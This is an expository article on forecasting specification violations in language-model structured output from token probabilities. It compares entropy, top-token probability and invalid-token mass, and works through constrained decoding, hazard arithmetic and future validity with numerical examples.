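# Predicting from Token Probabilities Whether a Language Model's Output Will Break Its Specification

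## What an output specification is and what the three signals measure

A large language model produces text one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Often another program reads that text and accepts only a certain form. For example, a booking service takes a JSON object (JSON is a common text format for named fields and their values), a calendar takes a function call, and a database takes a query. An output specification is the rule that defines this form. It can be a grammar, a JSON Schema (a standard language for stating which fields an object must have and what type each value takes), or any other rule that a program can use to accept or reject an output. A rejected output is a violation.

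Before choosing each token, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities might make it possible to predict a violation while the model is still generating the text. The three usual candidates for a warning signal are how spread out the probabilities are, how large the largest one is, and the total probability of the tokens that the specification forbids.

### From probabilities to text

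Before each token the model assigns a number, a logit, to every entry of its vocabulary, which holds about 128,000 tokens in the Llama 3 models and 262,000 in Gemma 3. The softmax function turns the logits ℓ into the next-token distribution:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ_w exp(ℓ(w))

A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it, and the model computes a new distribution for the longer text. This repeats until the rule picks an end-of-stream token or the output reaches its length limit. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to p. A temperature T divides every logit by T before the softmax, so a value below 1 sharpens the distribution and a value above 1 flattens it. Greedy decoding is the limit as T goes to zero.

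### Which tokens are still allowed

This procedure does not use the specification, so checking tokens against it requires a second program that reads the text so far (the prefix) and determines which tokens can come next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) does this with an incremental parser, which works on unfinished text. A token is allowed if at least one valid output begins with the prefix followed by that token, and disallowed otherwise. End-of-stream is allowed only when the prefix is already a complete valid output.

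Checking is difficult because tokens and grammar rules divide the text in different places. A single token may hold a whole unit of the grammar (`true`), a fragment of one (`tru`) or several at once (`}]`), and the text "12" may come from one token or from two. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2027) describes a checker that first converts the tokens to characters. A lexer then groups the characters into units, such as numbers, keywords or brackets, and a parser tests the sequence of units, using a stack to track which brackets are open. For example, in a grammar of sums with parentheses, the token "+" is allowed after "1" because "1+2" would complete the sum, but ")" is not allowed because there is no open bracket to close. After "(1", the token ")" is allowed.

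Real checkers sometimes misjudge which tokens are allowed. While proving a published algorithm correct in the proof assistant Lean, Bhat and colleagues found that it could allow end-of-stream before a unit was finished. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on samples whose validity was known. Most were right on more than 99% of the samples, but Formatron accepted only about 67% of valid SQL queries, apparently because it rejects column aliases. Such mistakes carry over into any number computed from the set of allowed tokens.

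### Four ways for an output to fail

Suppose the specification requires an object with one integer field, `age`, and the source text gives the age as 3.

| Output | Parses as JSON | Schema accepts it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"age": 3,}` | no | no | syntax violation |
| `{"age": "3"}` | yes | no | schema violation |
| `{"age": 3` (length limit reached) | no | no | truncated output |
| `{"age": 4}` | yes | yes | valid output, wrong answer |

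A syntax violation breaks the grammar of the format, for example with a stray comma. A schema violation breaks one of the schema's rules even though the output is valid JSON. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026), the schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter, but a GPT-5.6 model asked to name a street address returned `888_7th_avenue`.

An output cut off by a length limit also violates the specification, though every one of its tokens may have been allowed. Error messages are a poor guide to whether an output was truncated or contained a disallowed token. *templar* (2026), a study of radiology report templates, describes outputs in which the model abandoned one JSON object in the middle of a string and started another, and the parser reported an invalid control character. The finish reason that model interfaces return is more useful. Four models in the same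 study stopped after 11,541 to 21,623 tokens with the finish reason "length", leaving unfinished JSON.

A wrong answer that meets the specification is an error but not a violation, so no validator will catch it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that listed a musician's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist". The 21 models tested complied with schemas almost perfectly, but the best one got only 83.0% of individual values exactly right on text. A score that predicts wrong values may therefore be useless for predicting violations, and vice versa.

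Whether an output breaks its specification depends on the program that checks it as well as on the written rule. Verma counts a JSON object inside a Markdown code fence as a failure, while Li and colleagues strip the fence before they check. Verma's validator, the Python library Pydantic in its default mode, also converts types where it can, so it would accept the string "3" in the table as an integer, whereas a strict JSON Schema validator would reject it.

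### The three signals at one step

In an example with the same schema, the model has just written `{"age":`. It assigns a probability of 0.50 to " 3" as the next token, 0.20 to " 4", 0.25 to an opening quotation mark and 0.05 to " null".

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of this distribution, H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), where the natural logarithm gives a value in nats. Here H = 0.3466 + 0.3219 + 0.3466 + 0.1498 ≈ 1.165 nats. Entropy would be zero if one token had probability 1, and ln 4 ≈ 1.386 nats if all four tokens were equally likely.

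Top-token probability is max p(v), which is 0.50.

Invalid-token mass is the total probability on disallowed tokens:

m = Σ p(v), summed over every disallowed v

An integer cannot begin with a quotation mark or " null", so m = 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls the remainder, Z = 1 − m = 0.70, the feasible mass.

If the 0.25 and the 0.05 move to " 5" and " 6", the entropy is still 1.165 and the top probability is still 0.50, but m drops to zero. Entropy and top-token probability measure how uncertain the model is about the next token, so they don't distinguish uncertainty between two ages from uncertainty between a number and a string. Only m depends on the specification, and it is sensitive to the details. With the original probabilities, m is also zero if the checker enforces JSON syntax but not the schema, because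 a quotation mark and " null" are both valid at this point. If the schema permits a missing age, " null" is allowed and m is 0.25.

Whether the output breaks the specification also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding picks " 3" here, which is allowed, even though disallowed tokens have a total probability of 0.30. When the decoder samples at temperature 1 without a mask, m is exactly the chance that the next token is disallowed. Sampling at temperature 0.5 would lower the disallowed share to about 0.18, and sampling at temperature 2 would raise it to about 0.39, so a value of m is hard to interpret without the temperature. Once a disallowed token is in the text, no valid completion exists, so every further token is disallowed and m stays at 1.

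The first two signals take almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the distribution. Entropy takes one sum over the vocabulary, and the top probability takes one search for the maximum. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that, for whole outputs, averaged token entropy needs only one generation, while methods that compare answers need several.

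Invalid-token mass needs the checker at every step. Running the lexer and parser afresh on each candidate token takes seconds per step, according to Bhat and colleagues, so practical checkers do much of the work in advance. With the Llama 3 vocabulary, Li and colleagues measured the average time to find the allowed set for one token:

| Checker | JSON Schemas | Java |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26,258 µs | 309,514 µs |
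| LLGuidance | 73 µs | 1,352 µs |
| Li and colleagues' method | 2.3 µs | 2.4 µs |

Their own method is fast because it does some of the work in advance, which takes about 28 seconds for a JSON schema and nearly eight minutes for Java. Computing m therefore takes little compute for JSON, but for a programming language the amount depends heavily on the software. A decoder that already applies a mask has the set of allowed tokens, so it needs only one more sum to get m.

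Many interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. The top probability is still exact, but entropy becomes an approximation, and m becomes a lower bound because disallowed tokens that aren't returned go uncounted. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) measures m this way for the first token of a tool choice and reports how tight the bound is.

### From token scores to one score per output

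Deciding whether to accept or reject a 400-token output requires reducing its 400 entropies to one number. Four rules for doing this are common, and each is based on a guess about where failures come from.

The maximum takes the single worst step. The mean averages over all steps, and its weakness is dilution. Suppose an output has 40 tokens, 39 of them with an entropy of 0.02 nats and one with the 1.165 of the age example. The mean is 0.049, barely above that of an output with no doubtful step at all, while the maximum is 1.165. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) argues that this matters especially for programs, where one wrong operator can ruin everything, and proposes the mean of the K largest entropies as a compromise, since a lone spike may be harmless:

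U = (1/K) × (sum of the K largest H)

With K = 5, the value in that paper's main experiments, the 40-token output scores 0.249.

The fourth rule adds up the negative log-probabilities, −ln p, of the tokens the decoder chose, which gives the negative log-probability of the entire output. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compute this sum for greedy outputs, along with the maximum and the mean of the same terms. Greedy decoding always chooses the top token, so the sum depends only on top-token probabilities. Sampling can choose a less likely token. If the decoder draws " null" in the age example, that token adds 3.0 to the sum, although the top probability at that step is still 0.50. The sum also tends to grow with length, so a long correct output can score worse than a short broken one.

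### How to tell whether a score is any good

A risk score can be good in two ways. One is discrimination, which means ranking failures above successes. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank successes above failures.

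Forecasts should also be calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the outputs given a 10% risk, about 10% should fail. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts of similar value, takes the gap in each group between the average forecast and the actual failure rate, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. It penalises both poor calibration and uninformative forecasts, and lower is better.

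The risk-coverage curve is closer to what an operator cares about. The operator accepts outputs with risk scores below a threshold and sends the rest to a retry or to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted, and risk is the failure rate among them. The curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold changes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) summarizes the curve by the area under it.

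A forecaster can be good at discrimination and bad at calibration, or the reverse. Suppose 10% of outputs are violations. A forecaster that always gives 0.10 is calibrated on average but can't distinguish violations from valid outputs. Another gives 0.6 for every violation and 0.5 for every valid output, which separates the two perfectly even though both probabilities are far from the actual violation rates of 100% and 0%.

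| | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Risk at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 | 10% |
| 0.6 or 0.5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.241 | 0% |

The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but can't rank outputs, while the other forecaster ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. The constant gets the better Brier score, 0.090 against 0.241, even though the other forecaster is more useful for deciding which outputs to reject. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) writes the Brier score as the sum of two terms, one for miscalibration and one for the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known. The constant's score comes entirely from the second term, and the other forecaster's comes entirely from the first. The other forecaster is therefore easier to fix, because replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.5 with 0 removes all of its error, whereas no relabelling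 of a constant can produce a ranking.

A low ECE is weak evidence that a score works. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that on all the calibration measures known before it, always predicting the base rate does at least as well as reporting the true probabilities, even though a constant prediction cannot rank outputs. Raw entropy can rank outputs, but a value such as 1.165 nats is not a probability, so ECE and the Brier score apply only after fitting a conversion from nats to failure rates.

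### Why predict what a mask could prevent

Besides measuring m, a decoder that knows the allowed set can give every disallowed token probability zero and rescale the rest, which is called masking or constrained decoding. In the age example, " 3" rises to 0.714 and " 4" to 0.286, and the quotation mark can no longer appear. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every masked output that reaches end-of-stream satisfies the grammar. Where a mask takes little compute and covers the entire specification, forecasting syntax and schema violations is of little use, because they no longer happen. However, the proof doesn't cover outputs that never reach end-of-stream, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that masking guarantees neither termination nor a correct meaning.

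Many specifications also contain rules that the mask does not cover. Verma's schemas required a stated count to match the number of entities listed, and the main entity to be one of those listed. JSON Schema cannot express custom checks like these, and Verma concludes that they cannot be enforced during decoding. This is true of the tools people use, although a purpose-built checker could force the right count once the list is finished. Other rules, such as a requirement that a program pass its tests, cannot be checked until the output is complete.

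Saving computing time is now a somewhat weaker reason to predict violations from token probabilities. At XGrammar's 0.3 seconds per Java token, computing the masks alone for a 400-token program would take two minutes, so a signal that identified which outputs needed the check, with no extra computation, would be useful. Li and colleagues' faster method removes most of that time when the grammar stays the same, but it helps less when the grammar changes often or is very large. Preparing their SQL grammar took more than an hour and about 255 gigabytes of memory.

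Finally, some interfaces offer no mask, or not the one an application needs. This reason for forecasting was stronger a few years ago, as Reddy and colleagues now describe masking as widely deployed in commercial interfaces. But vendors differ in which schema features they support and how strictly they enforce them, and Verma notes that a pipeline that must run across several vendors keeps its schema in the prompt and validates the output afterwards. A forecast could save such a pipeline money by stopping an output early when it seems likely to break the schema, provided the interface returns token probabilities.

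## What probability theory says about the next token breaking the specification

To stop a failing output early, a pipeline has to convert a signal into a probability of failure. Invalid-token mass, m, converts exactly if the decoder samples each token, without a mask, from the same distribution used to calculate m. Entropy and top-token probability are much more loosely related to failure, and a little algebra shows how loosely.

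### The hazard of one token

In survival analysis, the hazard is the chance of failing at the next moment for something that has lasted until now. An output has lasted as long as at least one valid completion still exists. The decoder then draws exactly one token, so the probabilities of the disallowed tokens simply add up:

hazard = P(next token is disallowed | output valid so far) = Σ p(v) over disallowed v = m

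This holds even if the model is poorly calibrated. If the model gives " 4" a probability of 0.20, the true age may be 4 more or less often than one time in five, because the age doesn't depend on the model's probabilities. But whether the next token is disallowed depends only on the decoder's random draw, and m is the probability of drawing a disallowed token.

Every violation in a finished output begins with a disallowed token. For example, if the model stops before writing the closing brace, the disallowed token is end-of-stream. A truncated output can break the specification even if all its tokens were allowed, so truncation needs a separate count.

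### Adding up the hazards of a whole output

The first disallowed token can appear at step 1, or at step 2, and so on, but only at one of them, so these probabilities add up too. The chance that it appears at step t is the chance of reaching step t with a valid prefix, multiplied by the average of m_t over the runs that get there. Summing over all steps gives

P(the output contains a disallowed token) = E[m_1 + m_2 + … + m_τ]

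where E is the average over unmasked runs and τ is the step at which the first disallowed token appears or the output ends. The sum has to stop there because m stays at 1 after a violation.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which the model writes two letters, each A or B with probability 0.5, and the specification forbids only the string AA. At the first step m is zero, because both letters can still lead to a valid string. At the second step m is 0.5 after an A and zero after a B.

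| String | Probability without a mask | Sum of m | Probability with a mask | Product of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The average sum of m is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is exactly how often the model writes AA.

The example also shows that m can miss a failure that comes later. A quarter of all outputs fail, but m is zero at the first step because it measures only the chance that the next token breaks the specification. An earlier warning would require the expected sum of the masses at later steps, which depend on text the model hasn't written yet. Past masses aren't needed to tell whether the output has already failed, because a program that can compute m can check that directly. They help predict later failure only if high values tend to come before more high values,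 and probability theory can't establish whether they do.

Small hazards become large over a long output. If m is the same at each of n steps, the chance of drawing at least one disallowed token is 1 − (1 − m)^n:

| m at every step | 50 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.001 | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 99.3% | almost 100% |

With m = 0.001 and 500 tokens, the masses of a complete run add up to 0.5, but the chance of a violation is only 0.39 because runs that fail stop early. The average run lasts about 394 steps, and 394 × 0.001 is 0.39. Melcer and colleagues use the same formula for specifications where the error rate per token is roughly steady. Few formats are that uniform. A JSON object, for example, alternates between places where almost anything can follow and places where only a colon can, so the table is only a guide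 to orders of magnitude. How large m is in practice has to be measured experimentally.

The table also bears on how to combine many token scores into one. For sampled text, the right rule is a sum. If the masses do not depend on which allowed tokens the decoder draws, the chance of getting through every step is exactly the product of the feasible masses, Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_n, whose logarithm is a sum. An output with m = 0.001 at all 500 steps and one with m = 0.39 at a single step and zero elsewhere both have a 39% chance of failing, but their maximum values of m differ by a factor of almost 400. Their means are closer (0.001 and about 0.0008), but the mean ignores length, and a mean of 0.001 corresponds to a risk of only 5% in a 50-token output.

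Keeping violations to 1% of 500-token outputs requires an average m of about 0.00002. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens will usually miss a probability that small, particularly if it is spread over many rare tokens.

### Estimating the chance of a valid output from masked runs

Running the model many times and counting the valid outputs gives an estimate of how often a prompt leads to one. Masked runs can also provide this estimate, even though they never contain a disallowed token.

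A mask divides the probability of each allowed token by Z. A valid output y that the unmasked model writes with probability p(y) therefore has the masked probability

q(y) = p(y) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

as Reddy and colleagues show. Multiplying both sides by the product gives p(y) = q(y) × Z_1 × … × Z_T. The chance that the unmasked model writes something valid is the sum of p(y) over all valid outputs, so

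P(valid) = E_q[Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T]

where the average is over masked runs and a run that never finishes counts as zero. In the two-letter example this is 0.50 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, which is the right answer.

The rule about unfinished runs is easy to overlook. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that a masked decoder can keep opening brackets without ever closing them. The mask allows each token because a valid completion exists at some length, but not necessarily within the length limit. Suppose a tenth of masked runs hit the limit unfinished and the product is 0.9 in all the others. The chance of a valid output within the limit is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but discarding the unfinished runs before averaging gives 0.90.

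Statisticians call the product an importance weight, which corrects for sampling from a distribution other than the one of interest. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) derives it as the weight of a masked sample and notes that the normalising constant it estimates is the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, in which complete unmasked outputs are drawn and the invalid ones thrown away. If that rate is 0.61, as in the example with 500 tokens, one valid output takes about 1.6 tries on average. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of that rate, meaning that it is not systematically too high or too low. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states this as a general property of importance sampling.

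An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. In the two-letter example, a single masked run gives 0.5 or 1, never the true value of 0.75. A single unmasked run is noisier because it gives only 0 (invalid) or 1 (valid). Its variance is 0.1875, compared with 0.0625 for the masked run, so counting valid unmasked runs takes three times as many runs for the same precision. In general, the product's variance can never exceed that of counting, because the product always lies between 0 and 1. However, masking requires checking the full vocabulary at every step.

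Averaging the product of Z over valid outputs that a service has already collected from unmasked sampling, instead of over masked runs, gives too high a result unless the product is the same for every output. This is because outputs that went through risky steps are rarer among those valid outputs than among masked runs. In the two-letter example, the three valid strings are equally common without a mask, so the average is (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 instead of 0.75.

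*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the product in a sampling procedure. The decoder writes an output with the mask on, multiplies the feasible masses as it goes, and accepts the output with a probability equal to the product. If it retries until it accepts, the accepted outputs have the same relative frequencies as the unmasked model's valid outputs. The expected number of tries is 1/P(valid), as in plain rejection sampling.

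These calculations give a failure rate for a prompt, averaged over everything the model might write. An operator can use such rates to find that one schema will fail ten times as often as another, but not to predict which individual outputs will fail.

### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p

A greedy decoder makes no random draws, so its hazard at each step is either 0 or 1. It breaks the specification exactly when the most probable disallowed token is more probable than the most probable allowed token. The total probability of the allowed or disallowed tokens doesn't matter, so a prediction based on m can be wrong.

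Suppose one disallowed token has probability 0.30 and five allowed tokens have 0.14 each. Then m is 0.30, but the disallowed token is the most probable, so greedy decoding picks it and the output fails. Now suppose one allowed token has probability 0.40 and sixty disallowed tokens have 0.01 each. Then m doubles to 0.60, but greedy decoding picks the allowed token.

The value of m can be enough to predict the outcome when the grammar allows only one token, such as the colon after a field name. That token has all of the feasible mass, so greedy decoding is certain to pick it if m is below 0.5. If m is above 0.5, greedy decoding breaks the specification only if a single disallowed token is more probable than the colon.

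A greedy decoder always outputs the top token, so a program watching it can check whether that token breaks the specification and doesn't need a probability for the current step. For greedy outputs, m is useful only if it is associated with what happens at later steps or on other prompts of the same kind, and that association has to be measured.

When the decoder samples at temperature T, each probability becomes proportional to p(v)^(1/T), and the m that equals the hazard is the one computed from these new probabilities:

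| Temperature | One disallowed token at 0.30, five allowed at 0.14 | One allowed token at 0.40, sixty disallowed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.00002 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature therefore does not reliably prevent violations. It makes a violation less likely if the most probable token is allowed and the disallowed tokens are each unlikely, but more likely if the most probable token is itself disallowed.

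Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.95, then discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. In the 500-token example, suppose that at every step one allowed token has probability 0.999 and disallowed tokens share the remaining 0.001. With a top-p of 0.95, only the allowed token remains, and the chance of a violation drops from 39% to zero. Top-p helps much less when a single disallowed token has a high probability. In the example with a disallowed token at 0.30, a top-p of 0.9 keeps all six tokens and leaves m unchanged. A top-p of 0.5 raises m to 0.52, because it removes three of the five allowed tokens.

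A program that computes m from the model's raw distribution can therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk. It must apply the same temperature and truncation as the decoder before summing the probabilities.

### What token entropy mixes together

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) required any measure of uncertainty to have a property that determines how much token entropy can reveal about violations. If a choice is split into two successive choices, the total uncertainty should be the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. In Shannon's example, three options have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among all three at once, or first choose between the first option and the other two, at even odds, and then, half of the time, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy is about 1.011 nats either way.

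The next token splits in the same manner. First comes the choice between allowed and disallowed, with probabilities 1 − m and m, and then the choice of a token within that group. This gives

H = h(m) + (1 − m) × H(allowed) + m × H(disallowed)

Here h(m) = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability m. H(allowed) is the entropy among the allowed tokens after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, and H(disallowed) is the same for the disallowed tokens. The formula follows from writing each allowed probability as p = Zq, where q is the rescaled probability. Then −Σ p ln p over the allowed tokens equals −Z ln Z + Z × H(allowed). The same sum over the disallowed tokens equals −m ln m + m × H(disallowed), and adding the two gives the formula.

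In the "age" example from before, m is 0.30:

| Part | Calculation | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed or disallowed? | h(0.30) | 0.611 |
| Which allowed token? (" 3" or " 4") | 0.70 × 0.598 | 0.419 |
| Which disallowed token? (quotation mark or " null") | 0.30 × 0.451 | 0.135 |
| Total | | 1.165 |

Only the first part is about the form of the output, and it makes up about half of the total. The second part is uncertainty about the age, which might help predict a wrong answer but is irrelevant to whether this token breaks the schema.

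In a free-text field, almost all of the entropy can come from the second part. If a hundred words are equally likely to come next in a product description and all are allowed, the entropy is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats and m is zero. An alarm based on entropy would go off throughout the description.

The opposite case, where entropy is low but a violation is likely, is more dangerous. Reddy and colleagues describe a model that is asked for JSON but puts most of its first-token probability on openings such as "Ok", because it would naturally answer in prose. Suppose the prose opening has probability 0.98 and the opening brace has 0.02. Then m is 0.98 and a violation is nearly certain, but the entropy is only 0.098 nats. If the probabilities were swapped, the entropy would be the same, but the output would almost certainly be safe at this step.

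Because of this symmetry, low entropy alone can't show whether m is near 0 or near 1. None of the three parts can be negative, so h(m) is at most H. An entropy of 0.05 nats therefore means that m is either below about 0.009 or above about 0.991. If a system's outputs are nearly always valid, the low end is the much better guess, but that guess may stop being safe after a change of prompt or model.

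Entropy is the most useful for predicting violations where the grammar allows only one token. H(allowed) is then zero, so all of the entropy comes from the possibility of a violation. Half a nat of entropy where a colon must follow indicates a real risk of a violation, but in the middle of a name it may only reflect uncertainty among allowed tokens. An entropy score that covers only positions with one allowed token should therefore predict violations better than an average over the whole output. Finding those positions requires some knowledge of the specification, but for a fixed JSON template it may be much simpler than computing the full set of allowed tokens.

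### What the top token can settle

Let P be the top-token probability. One check, of the top token alone, is enough to bound m:

- if the top token is allowed, m is at most 1 − P;
- if the top token is disallowed, m is at least P.

In the first case, the top token is allowed, so the allowed tokens total at least P and m is at most 1 − P. In the second case, the top token is disallowed and counts toward m, so m is at least P. Neither bound can be tightened without more information, because the two greedy examples reach them exactly. In those examples, m was 0.60 when an allowed top token had probability 0.40, and 0.30 when a disallowed top token had probability 0.30.

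So if the top token has probability 0.99, checking whether it is allowed shows whether m is at most 0.01 or at least 0.99. Without the check, a high top-token probability is as ambiguous as low entropy. When the top-token probability is low, m can still fall in a wide range after the check. If the top token is allowed and has probability 0.20, m can be anything from 0 to 0.80.

Even the favourable bound weakens quickly as the output gets longer. If the top token is allowed and has probability 0.99 at each of 500 steps, the chance of a violation could be anywhere from zero to 99.3%, depending on how much of the remaining 0.01 at each step lies on forbidden tokens.

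Checking more tokens narrows the range. If an interface returns the k most likely tokens, m is at least the total probability of the disallowed ones among them, and at most that total plus the probability of all the tokens not returned. In the age example, the top three tokens are " 3", the quotation mark and " 4", with a combined probability of 0.95. Only the quotation mark is disallowed, with a probability of 0.25. The tokens not returned have a total probability of 0.05, so m is between 0.25 and 0.30. The true value is 0.30 because the fourth token, " null", is also disallowed.

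A program can also estimate m by checking only tokens drawn at random. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) begin with a simple version of this method in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. The program draws tokens from the model's distribution and checks each one until it has found two allowed tokens. If it rejected n tokens, it estimates Z, the probability that a drawn token is allowed, as 1/(n + 1). This estimate is right on average, because the chance of exactly n rejections is (n + 1)Z²(1 − Z)^n. Multiplying by 1/(n + 1) and summing over n gives Z² × (1/Z) = Z.

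In the age example this takes fewer than three checks on average, instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. But the estimate can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and when m is small it is almost always 1, which corresponds to no risk. That makes it too crude an alarm for a single step of a single output. Lipkin and colleagues use such estimates to correct the weights of many parallel outputs, where errors average out. Their adaptive version never draws the same rejected token twice and uses the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first allowed one. It is also right on average and usually needs fewer checks than the simple version.

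### The cost of masking one step

If the decoder does apply a mask, m takes on a second meaning. It then determines how far the mask moves the next-token distribution away from the model's own. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over tokens drawn from the masked distribution q. Every allowed token has q(v) = p(v)/Z, so the ratio is always 1/Z and the average is immediate:

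KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) ln(q(v)/p(v)) = ln(1/Z) = −ln Z

Swapping p and q makes the divergence infinite whenever m is above zero, because the mask gives zero probability to tokens that the model might produce.

In the age example, −ln Z is −ln 0.70 = 0.357 nats. It is about 0.001 nats when m is 0.001, and 3.9 nats when m is 0.98, as in the prose opening. A decoder that redraws until it gets an allowed token makes 1/Z draws on average, an interpretation Lipkin and colleagues also give. That is 1.4 draws in the age example and 50 for the prose opening.

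Masking is also the cheapest possible intervention by this measure. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, shows that for any distribution r that uses only allowed tokens,

KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ q) − ln Z

The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only if r is the masked distribution, so any other way of forcing an allowed token changes the model's probabilities more than masking does.

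At a single step −ln Z contains no information that m lacks, since one is a function of the other. Its advantage is that it adds up over steps. Reddy and colleagues call the expected total over a masked run the "projection tax". The same term also sits inside the negative log-probability of an output, one of the four common ways to score a whole output. For each allowed token,

−ln p(v) = −ln q(v) − ln Z

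For " 4" in the age example this is 1.609 = 1.253 + 0.357, up to rounding. The first part reflects the choice of " 4" over " 3", and the second reflects the risk of breaking the schema. In a free-text field with a hundred equally likely words, the first part is 4.6 nats per token and the second is zero. A long description can therefore raise the ordinary score even when there is no risk of breaking the schema. Summing only −ln Z avoids this problem but requires the checker.

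A low probability for the permitted tokens does not imply that the masked answer is wrong. The model may be able to produce the correct answer but put most of its probability on beginning with "The answer is". Reddy and colleagues argue that forcing a model through many unlikely tokens can damage the answer that follows, but this is an empirical claim that the formula doesn't prove. Le adds that these results concern distributions, so they don't guarantee anything about an individual greedy output.

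Making the smallest change at each step does not always give the smallest change to the whole output. In the two-letter example, half of the masked runs start with A and require a change of ln 2 = 0.693 nats at the second step, while the other half require none, so the average change is 0.347 nats. Giving AB, BA and BB a probability of one third each, which keeps the model's own proportions among the valid strings, would require a change of only −ln 0.75 = 0.288 nats. The mask does worse because it leaves A and B equally likely as first letters, even though, without the mask, A leads to a valid string half of the time and B always does. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) calls this probability of reaching a valid string future validity.

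## Valid prefixes that can no longer be finished

An output can still fail when the model puts little probability on invalid tokens. It may already have entered a part of the grammar from which the model rarely finishes correctly, or it may reach the length limit before it is complete, even though the grammar allows every token.

### The chance of finishing from here

Write Φ(x) for the future validity of a prefix x, the probability that the model, continuing from x without a mask, ends with a valid output. A disallowed token makes a valid ending impossible, so only allowed tokens contribute:

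Φ(x) = Σ p(v) Φ(xv), summed over every allowed v

Subtracting both sides from 1 splits the total risk in two:

1 − Φ(x) = m + Σ p(v) (1 − Φ(xv)), summed over every allowed v

Here m is the risk at the next token, and the sum is the risk at all later tokens. The sum can be large even when m is zero.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a grammar that accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Suppose the model always writes five digits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability each time. The 32 possible strings are then equally likely, and 15 of them, or 47%, break the grammar. But m is zero at the first step, because both digits can begin a valid string. After a 0, the output is valid only if the next four digits are also 0, which has probability 1/16. After a 1, every output is valid. Entropy is 0.693 nats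 and top-token probability is 0.5 after either digit, although the chance of failure is 94% after a 0 and zero after a 1.

A mask biases the outputs here, as it did in the two-letter example. It leaves the first digit at even odds and forces four zeros after a 0, so it produces 00000 half of the time. The 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so the right share is 1/17. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability of each next token, given that the output ends up valid:

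P(v | valid) = p(v) Φ(xv) / Σ p(w) Φ(xw), summed over every allowed w

| First digit | p | Φ | p × Φ | Correct probability | Probability with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/32 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

Masking amounts to setting Φ to 1 for every allowed token, so it gives the correct probabilities only if Φ is the same for all of them.

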